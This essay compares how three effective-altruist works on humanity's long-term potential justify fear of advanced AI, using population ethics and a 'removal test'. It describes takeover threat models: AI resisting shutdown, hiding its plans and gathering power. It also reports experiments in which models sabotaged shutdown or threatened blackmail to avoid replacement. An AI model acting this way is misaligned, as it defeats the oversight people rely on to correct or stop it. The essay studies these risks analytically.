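# Humanity's long-term potential as the reason to fear AI in The Precipice, The Most Important Century and What We Owe the Future

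## The three works and what each says AI could destroy

*The Precipice* (2020), *The Most Important Century* (2021) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argue, for general readers, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could settle humanity's fate for a very long time. The first is a book by Toby Ord and the third a book by William MacAskill, both philosophers at Oxford when they wrote. The second is a series of blog posts by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. All three writers have close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can.

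The three works describe different losses. In The Precipice, Ord writes about humanity's "longterm potential", meaning the whole range of futures still open to it. In The Most Important Century, Karnofsky writes that this century's AI could determine the character of a galaxy-wide civilization, perhaps one of conscious computer simulations of people. MacAskill's main worry about AI in What We Owe the Future is that it could fix one set of values in place indefinitely. In all three cases, most of what would be lost lies thousands or millions of years away. Many people are alarmed by AI but have no particular feelings about a future that distant, so it matters how much of each argument they can still accept.

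### Authors, dates and readers

Bloomsbury published Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) in Britain on 5 March 2020, and the 480-page American edition followed on 24 March. Ord writes that he came to the subject "only reluctantly", after years of work on global health and poverty, and that he moved the technical detail into endnotes and appendices to reach a "diverse readership". His survey of dangers runs from asteroids to engineered diseases and gives 13 pages, 137 to 149, to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals do not match human values. According to *Book Review*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first sixty pages are spent persuading readers that everyone dying would be really bad. The AI pages have also circulated on their own. A LessWrong user who thought them the best short introduction to the problem copied them into a post, *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. The magazine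 Nautilus published an extract, *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, in April 2020.

Karnofsky's series appeared on his blog, Cold Takes, in the summer of 2021. His outline, Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series*, announced eleven posts, and a guest post brings the total to twelve. Six deal with AI itself. Four of those are about when it will arrive, and only the guest post is about why AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The other six cover the galaxy, simulated minds, economic growth and what to do. Karnofsky hoped above all to reach people "whose goal is to make the world better", and in his summary, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he admitted that the thesis has "a wacky, sci-fi feel".

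A year later, Karnofsky began a sequel. In *Implications of The Most Important Century*, he wrote that the first series had said little about what anyone could do, and that a key focus of the new one would be misaligned AI "disempowering humans entirely". He published one of the later posts, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, in June 2022 and others that November and December. The 2021 and 2022 arguments differ enough that a judgment about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

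*What We Owe the Future* was published in 2022. MacAskill (2022), in *Announcing What We Owe the Future*, called it "a complement to The Precipice". AI is central to one of its ten chapters, "Value Lock-In". The chapter on extinction covers other dangers, including engineered pathogens and war between great powers.

Ord and MacAskill helped start the same giving society, Giving What We Can. Karnofsky claims almost no originality and credits years of discussion among effective altruists. Their agreement that AI matters enormously is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that view independently.

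### Existential risk, and why AI was already on the list

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship might qualify if no one could ever overthrow it, but not if it collapsed after ten years, however many people it murdered, because humanity could recover. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, is very similar.

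Bostrom's wording covers both annihilation, which kills everyone alive at the time, and a permanent cut in humanity's potential, which might kill nobody. He wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the world wars and the great epidemics were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though nobody who lost a family in one of them would have seen it that way.

Nick Bostrom included AI in his list of existential risks from the start. He ranked the ways intelligent life could suddenly die out, very roughly by likelihood, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

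Burden (2023) traces the worry back further in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion" and, if it were docile enough to tell people how to control it, would be the last invention they needed to make. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge raised the possibility of human extinction in 1993. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and it later shifted its focus to the dangers. Steve Omohundro then gave a reason to expect trouble even from harmless-looking goals. Whatever a system aims at, it will do better if it keeps running and gains resources, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Bostrom gathered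 these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), just as neural networks trained with large amounts of data and computing power were starting to produce striking results.

By 2020 the argument was well developed, though most of it was theory. It treated AI systems as agents that single-mindedly maximize some quantity. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously work like that. When the three authors wrote, it was an open question whether very capable AI must work that way.

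### Longtermism and the view that cuts against it

MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist might pay for a seed vault that nobody is likely to open for a thousand years, even though the money could do some good today. MacAskill bases this view on three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better. Bykvist notes that this is the weak version of longtermism. The strong version, which MacAskill has defended elsewhere with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, is that influencing the long-term future matters more than anything else.

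Plant doubts that the premises establish even the weak conclusion. He suggests replacing "future people" with "philosophers": philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but it doesn't follow that helping them is a key priority. To show that something comes first, and not just that it matters, one has to compare it with the alternatives. Arguments about AI have the same gap.

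A different objection challenges the first premise. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so a couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy have done nothing bad to anyone. Plant quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan that morality is "in favour of making people happy but indifferent about making happy people". EA Forum's *Person-affecting views* gives two of the view's several forms, both from Derek Parfit. The narrow form counts an outcome as bad only if it is bad for the people who exist in it, while the wide form also allows that an outcome can be bad if people would have benefited more in another available outcome. The main rival is the total view. *Population Ethics* explains that, on this view, having a happy child is good in itself, apart from what the child does for others.

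The two views differ enormously on how bad extinction would be. Both count the deaths of everyone alive, but only the total view adds the loss of all the happy people who would have come later. Elliott Thornley, who rejects person-affecting views, wrote in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT, 2024) that if such views are true, effective altruists are probably spending far too much on existential risk.

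A person-affecting view still leaves reasons to care about the future. Bykvist observes that one can care about the wellbeing of people who will exist whatever we do, and want to prevent lives of misery, without seeing any gain in creating happy ones. Someone with this view may be indifferent to an empty galaxy but horrified by one full of prisoners. This matters for AI because several of the futures the three authors fear are populated.

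### The removal test

Ord dedicated *The Precipice* partly to "the seven billion now alive" and partly to "the trillions to come". Both groups have something to lose from AI. The present stakes are the deaths, suffering and loss of freedom that AI could bring to people now alive and their children. The far-future stakes are the good and bad outcomes that depend on AI for people, or other minds, living long after them.

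Whether an AI disaster would mainly threaten people already born or people born later depends partly on when it happens. If AI able to overpower humanity arrives in ten years, nearly everyone it endangers is already alive, but if it takes ninety, hardly any of them are. All three works appeared before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Plant remarked that year that human-level AI now seemed "a very present concern".

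The removal test separates the two kinds of stake. Take an author's factual premises about AI as given, including how likely and how soon. Give the far future no weight at all, which is harsher than most person-affecting views. Then see which of four conclusions still follow:

1. AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, is a real possibility.
2. It would be very bad.
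3. Preventing it deserves resources ahead of other causes.
4. People should develop AI more slowly or more carefully.

Conclusion 1 is a factual claim, so setting aside humanity's long-term future should not affect it. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) shows how clearly the factual claims can be separated from the value of that future. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises. Only the last is that the full disempowerment of humanity, its lasting loss of control over its own future, would be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent by 2070, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent. Dropping the last premise cannot lower the probability, since five claims are at least as likely to be true together as the same five plus another.

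Conclusion 2 is less secure than it looks. An AI takeover that killed everyone would be very bad on any view that gives weight to people alive today. A takeover that left people safe and comfortable, but with no further say in where civilization goes, is harder to judge without considering the future.

An argument can support the first two conclusions without supporting the third and fourth, which require comparisons. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to give away. A malaria charity could use it to save 200,000 lives, at $5,000 each. AI safety researchers could use it to lower by one in a million the chance of a takeover that would kill all eight billion people, which is worth 8,000 lives on average. Even if the foundation accepts that a takeover is possible and would be dreadful, the money should go to malaria. But if a takeover would also prevent a trillion future people from ever living,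 the research is worth another million lives on average, far more than the malaria charity would save.

Slowing down can fail in the same way. Say a year's delay would cut the chance of takeover by one in a thousand, saving eight million present lives on average, but would also hold back AI-designed medicines that would have saved twenty million people. Counting only people now alive, the delay does more harm than good. Including the trillion future people would add a billion lives to the average number saved by the delay, which would then do more good than harm.

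The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the researchers could cut the risk by one in ten thousand, they would save 800,000 present lives on average, more than the malaria charity would, even without counting future people. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a similar question about public policy in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. Failing the removal test does not make a conclusion false. Someone who gives future people real weight can still hold it, but has to defend that weight as well as the factual claims about AI.

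## The Precipice: how advanced AI could take control from humanity

When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the most striking AI systems played games. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours, and within eight it was better at Go than any human. Other programs learned dozens of Atari video games using only the score and the pixels on the screen. Ord saw this breadth as a sign that researchers might one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any mental task. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces thirteen pages of the book about what could happen if they did.

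### Intelligence and control

Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and not the reverse. Ord attributes this to humans' mental abilities. He writes that humanity, unlike any other species, could choose from a huge variety of futures if enough people wanted to. Speaking to Andy Fitch of the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gave a longer list of these abilities: general intelligence, the ability to learn, and the ability to communicate and cooperate.

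Ord then supposes that sometime this century researchers build an AGI that surpasses people in almost every domain. Humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. He argues that without a very good plan for keeping control, they should expect to lose it as well.

One plan would be to make AI that always obeys. Another would be to let AI act freely but give it goals that match human ones, so that it builds a future humans also want. Ord reports that the few people working on such plans were finding them far harder than they had expected, and that they were also the most prominent people raising concerns.

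### Why human values are hard to specify

Ord thought a leading route to AGI combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. Deep learning trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards for some actions and penalties for others, and a reward function determines what earns a reward. A game-playing system, for example, might earn a reward for each point it scores.

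Designers can write the reward function, or the system can infer it by watching an expert. A drone, for example, might learn from a skilled pilot that flying close to obstacles is bad and reaching the destination is good. Ord thinks neither method is close to working for human values, because these values are too complex and subtle to write down and nobody can yet infer them in full from how people behave. People also disagree, change their minds and are often unsure what they value. Any near-term attempt would therefore give the AI a flawed copy of human values, with important parts missing.

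The missing parts might hardly matter in a weak system, but a powerful one could remake much of the world without them. Ord mentions *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from harm so carefully that people have almost nothing left to do. Even this is close to his best case, because it assumes that developers are trying to give their AI human values, when some might instead be trying to win a war or make money.

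### Why an AI might resist being switched off

Ord doubts that the obvious remedy for an AI that starts to go wrong, switching it off, would work for long. His reason is the one Omohundro gave, that an agent that maximizes its reward can get no reward once it is off. The agent would therefore resist being switched off because survival is an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for reaching other goals, and not because it felt fear or resentment.

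Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI expects to earn 100 more units of reward if it keeps running, and there is a 5 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Disabling the switch would reduce its reward by 1 unit but prevent an average loss of 5, so an AI that only maximizes reward would disable it. If it had only 10 units left to earn, disabling the switch would prevent an average loss of half a unit, so it would leave the switch alone. Ord's argument therefore depends on how far ahead the AI plans. A system whose only goal is this afternoon's task has much less reason to seize control than one with a goal that will take years.

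The same reasoning leads to other instrumental goals. With a new reward function, the agent would earn less of what it currently finds rewarding, so it would resist the change. More computers, money or human helpers would help it earn more reward. Control over the world would secure all of this. Because people would interfere if they noticed, the agent would have a reason to hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it.

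Sceptics sometimes ask how an AI could be smart enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that nobody wanted it to. Ord answers that it would see this, and would therefore have a motive to deceive us. Researchers don't know how to build a system that, on discovering that its values differ from ours, changes its values and not just its tactics.

### Taking control without robots

An AI would not need an army of robots if it could get people to fight for it by persuading, paying or threatening them. Ord points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power over large parts of the world mainly by persuading other people to fight for them.

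Ord sketches one possible route to control. The AI first spreads copies of itself so that it is hard to remove. It then gathers computing power, money and human helpers, using methods that criminals have already used. At that point it is about as powerful as a large criminal organization, but it still has to gain power over whole countries. Ord admits that this last stage is more speculative, and he lists several ways it might happen, some of which would kill a great many people. He means the sketch as a lower bound, because a system much cleverer than people might find a way no one has thought of.

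Ord gives two reasons why somebody who understood all this might still build such a system. Researchers disagree about the danger, so the ones who worry least may be the ones who go ahead. And a developer who expects to receive most of the benefits may accept a 10 percent risk of a disaster that would fall on everyone. Governments can sometimes restrain companies in this position, but they face the same temptation, and Ord thinks a treaty on AI would be even harder to verify than one on biological weapons.

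Ord also mentions dangers that don't require a sudden seizure of power. People might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until little is left for humans to decide, or someone might deliberately misuse a very powerful system.

### Which claims need a long future

Nearly everything so far is a claim about what AI could do and why. The table lists Ord's claims in order, ending with his judgments.

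| Ord's claim | Does it need a long future? |
|---|---|
| Humans control their future because of their mental abilities. | No |
| AI may surpass those abilities this century. | No |
| Nobody yet knows how to give an AI human values. | No |
| A capable agent would have reasons to stay on, keep its goals, gain resources and hide its plans. | No, though the AI must plan some way ahead |
| It could take control without robots. | No |
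| Someone may build it despite the danger. | No |
| Humanity would lose control. | No |
| Humanity would lose control permanently. | Yes, for "permanently" to make the loss any worse |
| This could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. | Yes |
| A dystopia might be "locked in forever". | Yes for "forever", no for the dystopia |
| People should develop AI "with due caution". | Only if a takeover would not be bad enough for people now alive |

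Under the removal test, Ord can still predict that a takeover would last forever, but he can't count anything that happens after people now alive and their children are dead. For those people, a dictatorship that lasts two hundred years is no better than one that lasts a billion.

Ord's causal argument therefore passes the test, but it doesn't show that a takeover would be terrible for the people who lived through it. Ord writes that a takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity", and that with luck it could even turn out well. To show that people alive today should dread it, he would need another argument about what an AI in control would do to them.

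### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and later

Ord considers AI the most speculative of the major risks in his book. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had called the worry "very much a fringe argument". To show that it wasn't, Ord relied on a survey that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues conducted in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to every researcher who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 they contacted replied.

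On average, the respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10 percent chance of this by 2025. Half of them saw at least a 5 percent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Ord found this remarkable, and wondered in how many other fields researchers saw a one in twenty chance that success would be a disaster. The respondents were still hopeful on the whole, with a median probability of 20 percent for an extremely good outcome.

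The dates were much less firm than they look. Grace and colleagues asked some of the respondents a question that should have been nearly equivalent, when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the average forecast was 2138 instead of 2061. Ord mentions the later date only in an endnote. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. Ord was right to treat the survey as a guide to what experts found plausible rather than to when AGI would arrive.

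*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest survey in the series with published results, which was run in autumn 2023 and had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outdoing people at every task had moved earlier, to 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was again 5 percent, with a mean of 9 percent, and 38 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran the survey again in 2024 and that the results were still to come.

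In 2023 the researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16 percent. When they asked a different group about the next 100 years only, the median was the same and the mean was 14 percent, so respondents apparently expected most of the danger to come within that period. The question is hard to use for the removal test because it combines extinction with disempowerment. A respondent who answered 10 percent might have been thinking mostly of either one.

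These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed thousands of answers that researchers wrote in their own words, and found that most of the worries were more immediate and social than extinction. That doesn't contradict the surveys, since someone can worry mainly about misinformation and still think there is a 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

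The respondents have sometimes greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2023 they expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. By July 2026, Ord was discussing with the podcast host Rob Wiblin an AI's disproof of a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The 2016 respondents gave a 10 percent chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2025. That did not happen, which was the outcome they considered 90 percent likely.

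Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two questions are too different to measure the change.

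### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Unaligned AI is the largest risk, at 1 in 10. He gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

Ord reaches his estimate of the risk from AI, about 1 in 10, in two steps. He starts with a roughly even chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within the century, which he takes to be the view of experts. If it does, he thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that humanity loses its longterm potential as a result. He says his estimates also draw on knowledge of the risks that he couldn't fit into his chapters. They allow for the efforts people will make to reduce the dangers, and he warns that any of them could be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent.

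Readers can't check Ord's 1 in 10 estimate the way they can check his argument. Someone could accept every step from chimpanzees to takeover and still think the chance was 1 in 1,000. The estimate also covers existential catastrophes in which AI takes over but leaves people alive, and Ord doesn't say how much of the 1 in 10 comes from AI killing everyone. That figure would be more useful to anyone who cares only about people now alive.

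In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that he had rounded all his estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed much. He described the picture for AI as mixed, because companies were racing each other harder than before but governments had started to take the danger seriously.

Ord's views on timing and policy have changed more. In 2020 he wrote that those who urged caution agreed that AGI was decades away and typically wanted research on alignment, not regulation. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, and that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. If 2038 is about right, most of the people a takeover would endanger are already alive. He gave no new figure for the risk. He now favours a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until society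 has a compelling case for lifting it.

### Where the argument could fail

The comparison with chimpanzees may exaggerate what intelligence can do on its own. Human brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years, while human power has grown enormously, mostly because people learned to cooperate in larger groups and to build on what earlier generations knew. Hitler and Stalin were not the cleverest people in their countries. They took over existing political parties and governments, and depended on followers who were loyal to them or afraid of them. An AI smarter than any human might still have trouble getting a general to obey it.

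Ord has moved some way toward this view. He suggested to Wiblin that a superintelligence fresh from a data center might be like a brilliant new graduate, the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. He thought it could take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to match an experienced senior person.

A defender of the argument can reply that an AI could acquire whatever abilities win power. Businesses will pay for AI that can persuade, negotiate and organize, so developers have good reason to train it to do those things. Many copies of one system could also cooperate more closely than people do. This reply seems right to me about what is possible, but it means the danger depends on AI getting good at many different things and on people giving it opportunities to use those abilities.

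The size of the risk is harder to defend. If Ord's 1 in 5 risk given AGI comes entirely from takeovers of this kind, an AGI has to become able to take control, have a reason to do it, and then either kill everyone or keep control for good. If these three conditions are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 58 percent to give 1 in 5. Someone who thinks each is about 20 percent likely, and who agrees with Ord that there is an even chance of AGI, gets an overall risk of 1 in 250, 25 times lower than Ord's 1 in 10.

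Multiplying in this way can also mislead, because careless developers and very capable AI would make all three conditions more likely together. Companies and governments might also build thousands of AGIs over several decades, and a single failure could be enough for humanity to lose control. Whether 58 percent is reasonable depends mostly on whether one expects a typical AGI to seek power or only an unusual one.

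Anyone who gives the far future no weight can drop the requirement that control be permanent. With the sceptic's figures, the chance of a takeover of any length is 1 in 50, five times the chance of one that destroys humanity's potential. Some of those takeovers might be short or fairly harmless, so this doesn't make the danger to people alive today five times greater.

The most serious doubt is whether an AI would have a motive to take control. Ord's agent is the single-minded maximizer that Burden questioned. People follow habits, avoid risks and stop when something is good enough, and an AI might do the same. If it were content to finish a report reasonably well, it would have little reason to seek world domination. But an AI needn't be a perfect maximizer to cause trouble. It only has to want something badly enough, and plan far enough ahead, for human interference to be worth preventing.

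### How AI systems have behaved since

For a few years, developments in AI seemed to support the sceptics. The leading systems became language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that such models are not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in his book "doesn't directly apply" to them. They had also been trained on roughly a trillion words of human writing, including novels and works of ethics, which gave them plenty of information about human values. He thought the challenge had shifted from teaching AI what people value to making it care about those values.

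Then developers began using reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord described how this had led to goal-seeking and even deceptive "scheming". This behavior makes current systems more like those in *The Precipice*.

Experiments from 2025 bear on Ord's claim that an AI would resist being switched off. Researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish, in some runs even after being told to allow it. This closely resembles Ord's reasoning that staying on helps an AI complete its task. But when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told a model explicitly that shutting down mattered more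 than finishing the problems, it stopped interfering. The model may simply have been confused about which instruction took priority.

A test that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025 is harder to explain that way. Its researchers put 16 models from several developers to work in a fictional company. From the company's emails, a model could learn that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other ways to avoid replacement, so the test is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But it shows that a language model can work out that a human stands in its way and decide to act against him, without anyone telling it to protect itself.

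Neither experiment shows that the models had lasting goals like those of Ord's agent, which would lead them to plan for months and wait for the right moment. Even so, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but it places the danger much sooner than the decades both sides assumed in 2020.

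Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. People can read this reasoning, which makes it harder for the models to hide their plans, as Ord expected a dangerous AI to do. Ord told Wiblin that this was an extraordinary safety advantage that nobody had expected. He thinks research that gave up this advantage to make AI more capable could be among the most harmful ever done.

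## The Precipice: why lost potential makes loss of control a catastrophe

An AI that took control of the world might kill everyone, or it might look after people very well. Ord thinks either could be an existential catastrophe because of how he defines the term.

### What Ord means by an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). Anything that might cause this counts as an existential risk. In an April 2020 interview, Ord measured that potential by the best futures people could realistically reach, and said that an existential catastrophe would permanently destroy almost all of their value.

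Ord describes three ways this could happen. Humanity could go extinct. Civilization could collapse and never recover, leaving perhaps a few million farmers who can't rebuild industry. Or civilization could survive in an unrecoverable dystopia, "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

AI could cause any of the three, but a takeover that leaves people alive would most naturally count as a dystopia. In *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord writes that such a takeover could easily be an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently given up control of the future. Losing control is a catastrophe if the future the AI creates is far worse than the best one people could have reached, though an AI might happen to create a good future.

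Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI uses the same definition. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained it as the chance that humanity loses control of the future "in a negative way". The programme's list of topics mistakenly describes it as an estimate of AI causing human extinction.

Like other writers on the subject, Ord does not limit "existential risk" to extinction. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one writer who reserved the term for extinction.

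"Potential" is hard to define once humanity is no longer in charge. An all-powerful AI could create a wonderful world if it wanted to, so in one sense wonderful futures would still be open to humanity. Carlsmith notes in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that jumping out of a window is open to him in the same sense, even though he won't do it.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses an alternative, which is to define the catastrophe as a loss of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by how likely they are. A mild takeover can be a catastrophe under one definition but not the other. Suppose the best future open to humans is worth 100, but they have only a 1 in 5 chance of reaching it and will otherwise end up with nothing, so the expected value is 20. If an AI then takes over and guarantees a future worth 30, the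 value of the best available future falls from 100 to 30, but the expected value rises from 20 to 30.

### Five reasons to care, without the far future

The second chapter of *The Precipice* gives five reasons to care about existential risk: the present, the future, the past, the virtues of civilization and humanity's cosmic significance. Ord offers them as alternatives, so a reader who accepts any one has a reason to act. He said in an interview that he had never been comfortable with the usual argument, which multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by 10^30 future people. It struck him as a bit like a proof that zero equals one, where you can't find the mistake but are still sure there is one.

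Ord thinks the most obvious reason to fear an existential catastrophe is the harm to people alive at the time. In almost any realistic catastrophe, they would die early and see the ruin of everything they cared about. This reason applies fully to an AI that kills or enslaves people, even if the far future has no moral weight. But Ord concedes that a catastrophe could meet his definition without hurting anyone alive. In his example, everyone painlessly disappears at the end of a natural lifespan. A gentle AI takeover might be another.

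The reason that moves Ord most is humanity's future, meaning everything it might become. The removal test excludes all of this except the lives of today's children.

Ord's argument from the past begins with the statesman Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between generations. If nobody had passed on what they knew, we couldn't make even a crude iron shovel. Ord infers that we are trustees of an inheritance from some 10,000 generations, and that we would be the worst generation of all if we were the first to fail to pass it on. We owe this duty to the dead, or have it because of what they did for us, so it can survive the removal test.

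It is less clear that a takeover would violate this duty. An AI could preserve every library, language and recipe, and parents could still pass them on to their children. But they couldn't pass on control. Suppose a woman promised her father that she would leave the family farm to her son. She lets a company take it over on condition that her son can always live there on a good income, though he will never decide what to plant. It is hard to say whether she has kept her promise.

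In his argument from virtue, Ord treats humanity as one person. Our species is about 200,000 years old and a typical species lasts about a million years, so he compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but has little patience or foresight. On this scale, he says, a government that looks two elections ahead is like a teenager who thinks only about the next eight hours.

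Without the million years of future, humanity has less to lose, but building a machine that might kill everyone within a couple of decades would still be reckless. This criticism is about how people behave, so it holds even if the takeover turns out to be mild, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still driven recklessly. It therefore supports developing AI with more care, but it doesn't establish how bad a takeover would be.

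Cosmic significance adds the least here. Ord points out that Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life, but much of why this matters is what people might do over billions of years. An AI takeover also wouldn't leave the universe without intelligence, since the AI would remain, although it might not be conscious.

Jim Holt, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 2021, thought Ord had neglected a reason to fear extinction that concerns people alive today. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how we would feel if we knew that a supernova would destroy the Earth in a hundred years. Hardly any adult alive today would die sooner, yet Scheffler expects that the news would depress us profoundly. Friendship and games would keep their value, but searching for a cure for cancer or trying to build fairer institutions would lose some of their value,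 because they depend on other people to carry on the work.

Scheffler's point can also apply to AI. If an AI took over and found a cure for cancer, a cancer researcher might be delighted, but someone who had spent thirty years campaigning for democracy would have lost their life's work, even if the AI made their retirement comfortable. The person who suffers this loss is alive today, and the loss depends on what happens over the next few generations at most.

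### Comfort without control

Suppose that in 2045 AI systems take over the world without killing anyone. A nurse in Leeds now earns three times as much and needs to work only two days a week, and doctors can cure her mother's dementia. She can say and read whatever she likes. She still votes for the city council, but AI systems make all the important decisions. Nobody chose this arrangement or can end it. Her children and every later generation live on Earth in the same comfort until the planet becomes uninhabitable.

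By Ord's definition, this is almost certainly an existential catastrophe, even if nobody suffers. He thinks humanity could eventually settle billions of worlds, and in this example it stays on one. If the AI instead helped people settle those worlds and live splendidly there, most of humanity's potential might survive, and the loss of control alone might not count as an existential catastrophe.

On a person-affecting view, the takeover is bad only if it is bad for someone. The nurse is better off in most ways. The takeover will change who meets whom and when they have children, so before long everyone born will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Their lives are good, and on the narrow form of the view the takeover has not harmed them.

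Whether the nurse herself has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well. If all that matters is how her life feels to her, she has lost nothing. But if it also matters whether she gets what she wants, and she wanted to live in a country that governs itself, she is worse off in one respect even if she is happier.

For someone who values self-government for its own sake, the takeover is wrong from the first day. Legal guardianship offers a parallel. Suppose a guardian invests a woman's money well and finds her excellent doctors, but never lets her overrule a decision. She might end up richer and healthier, but if she was capable of running her own life, most people would still think the guardian had wronged her.

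The nurse would lose something under the AI even if, as a sceptic could reply, she never had much power. Her vote was one among tens of millions, and people in dictatorships don't have even that. But voters can remove a government together, and dictators eventually die. Nobody could remove the AI or outlive it.

How much this should matter to people now alive is debatable. If the nurse would accept AI rule in return for her mother's cure, she values self-government less than her mother's health, and many people would probably make the same choice. It is therefore much easier to show that a comfortable takeover would be bad than that it would be very bad. It would be far less bad than the deaths of eight billion people.

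The philosopher Leonard Dung faced this problem after arguing that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that "disempowerment" covers two very different worlds. Humans might receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but live well and be on good terms with the AI systems, or they might be poor and oppressed forever. The commenter thought the first world was acceptable and more or less what we should expect.

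A tiny share of income needn't leave people poor. World income is very roughly $100 trillion a year, and 1 percent of it would give each person about $125. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, 1 percent would give each person about $125,000.

Dung replied that he had mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. He considered the comfortable outcome significant too, but agreed that it differed from those in ethically important ways. Dung and the commenter then discussed whether AI systems would fight humans at all. The commenter argued that war is costly and risky, so AI systems would usually do better to trade and compromise, even if they cared nothing for human welfare.

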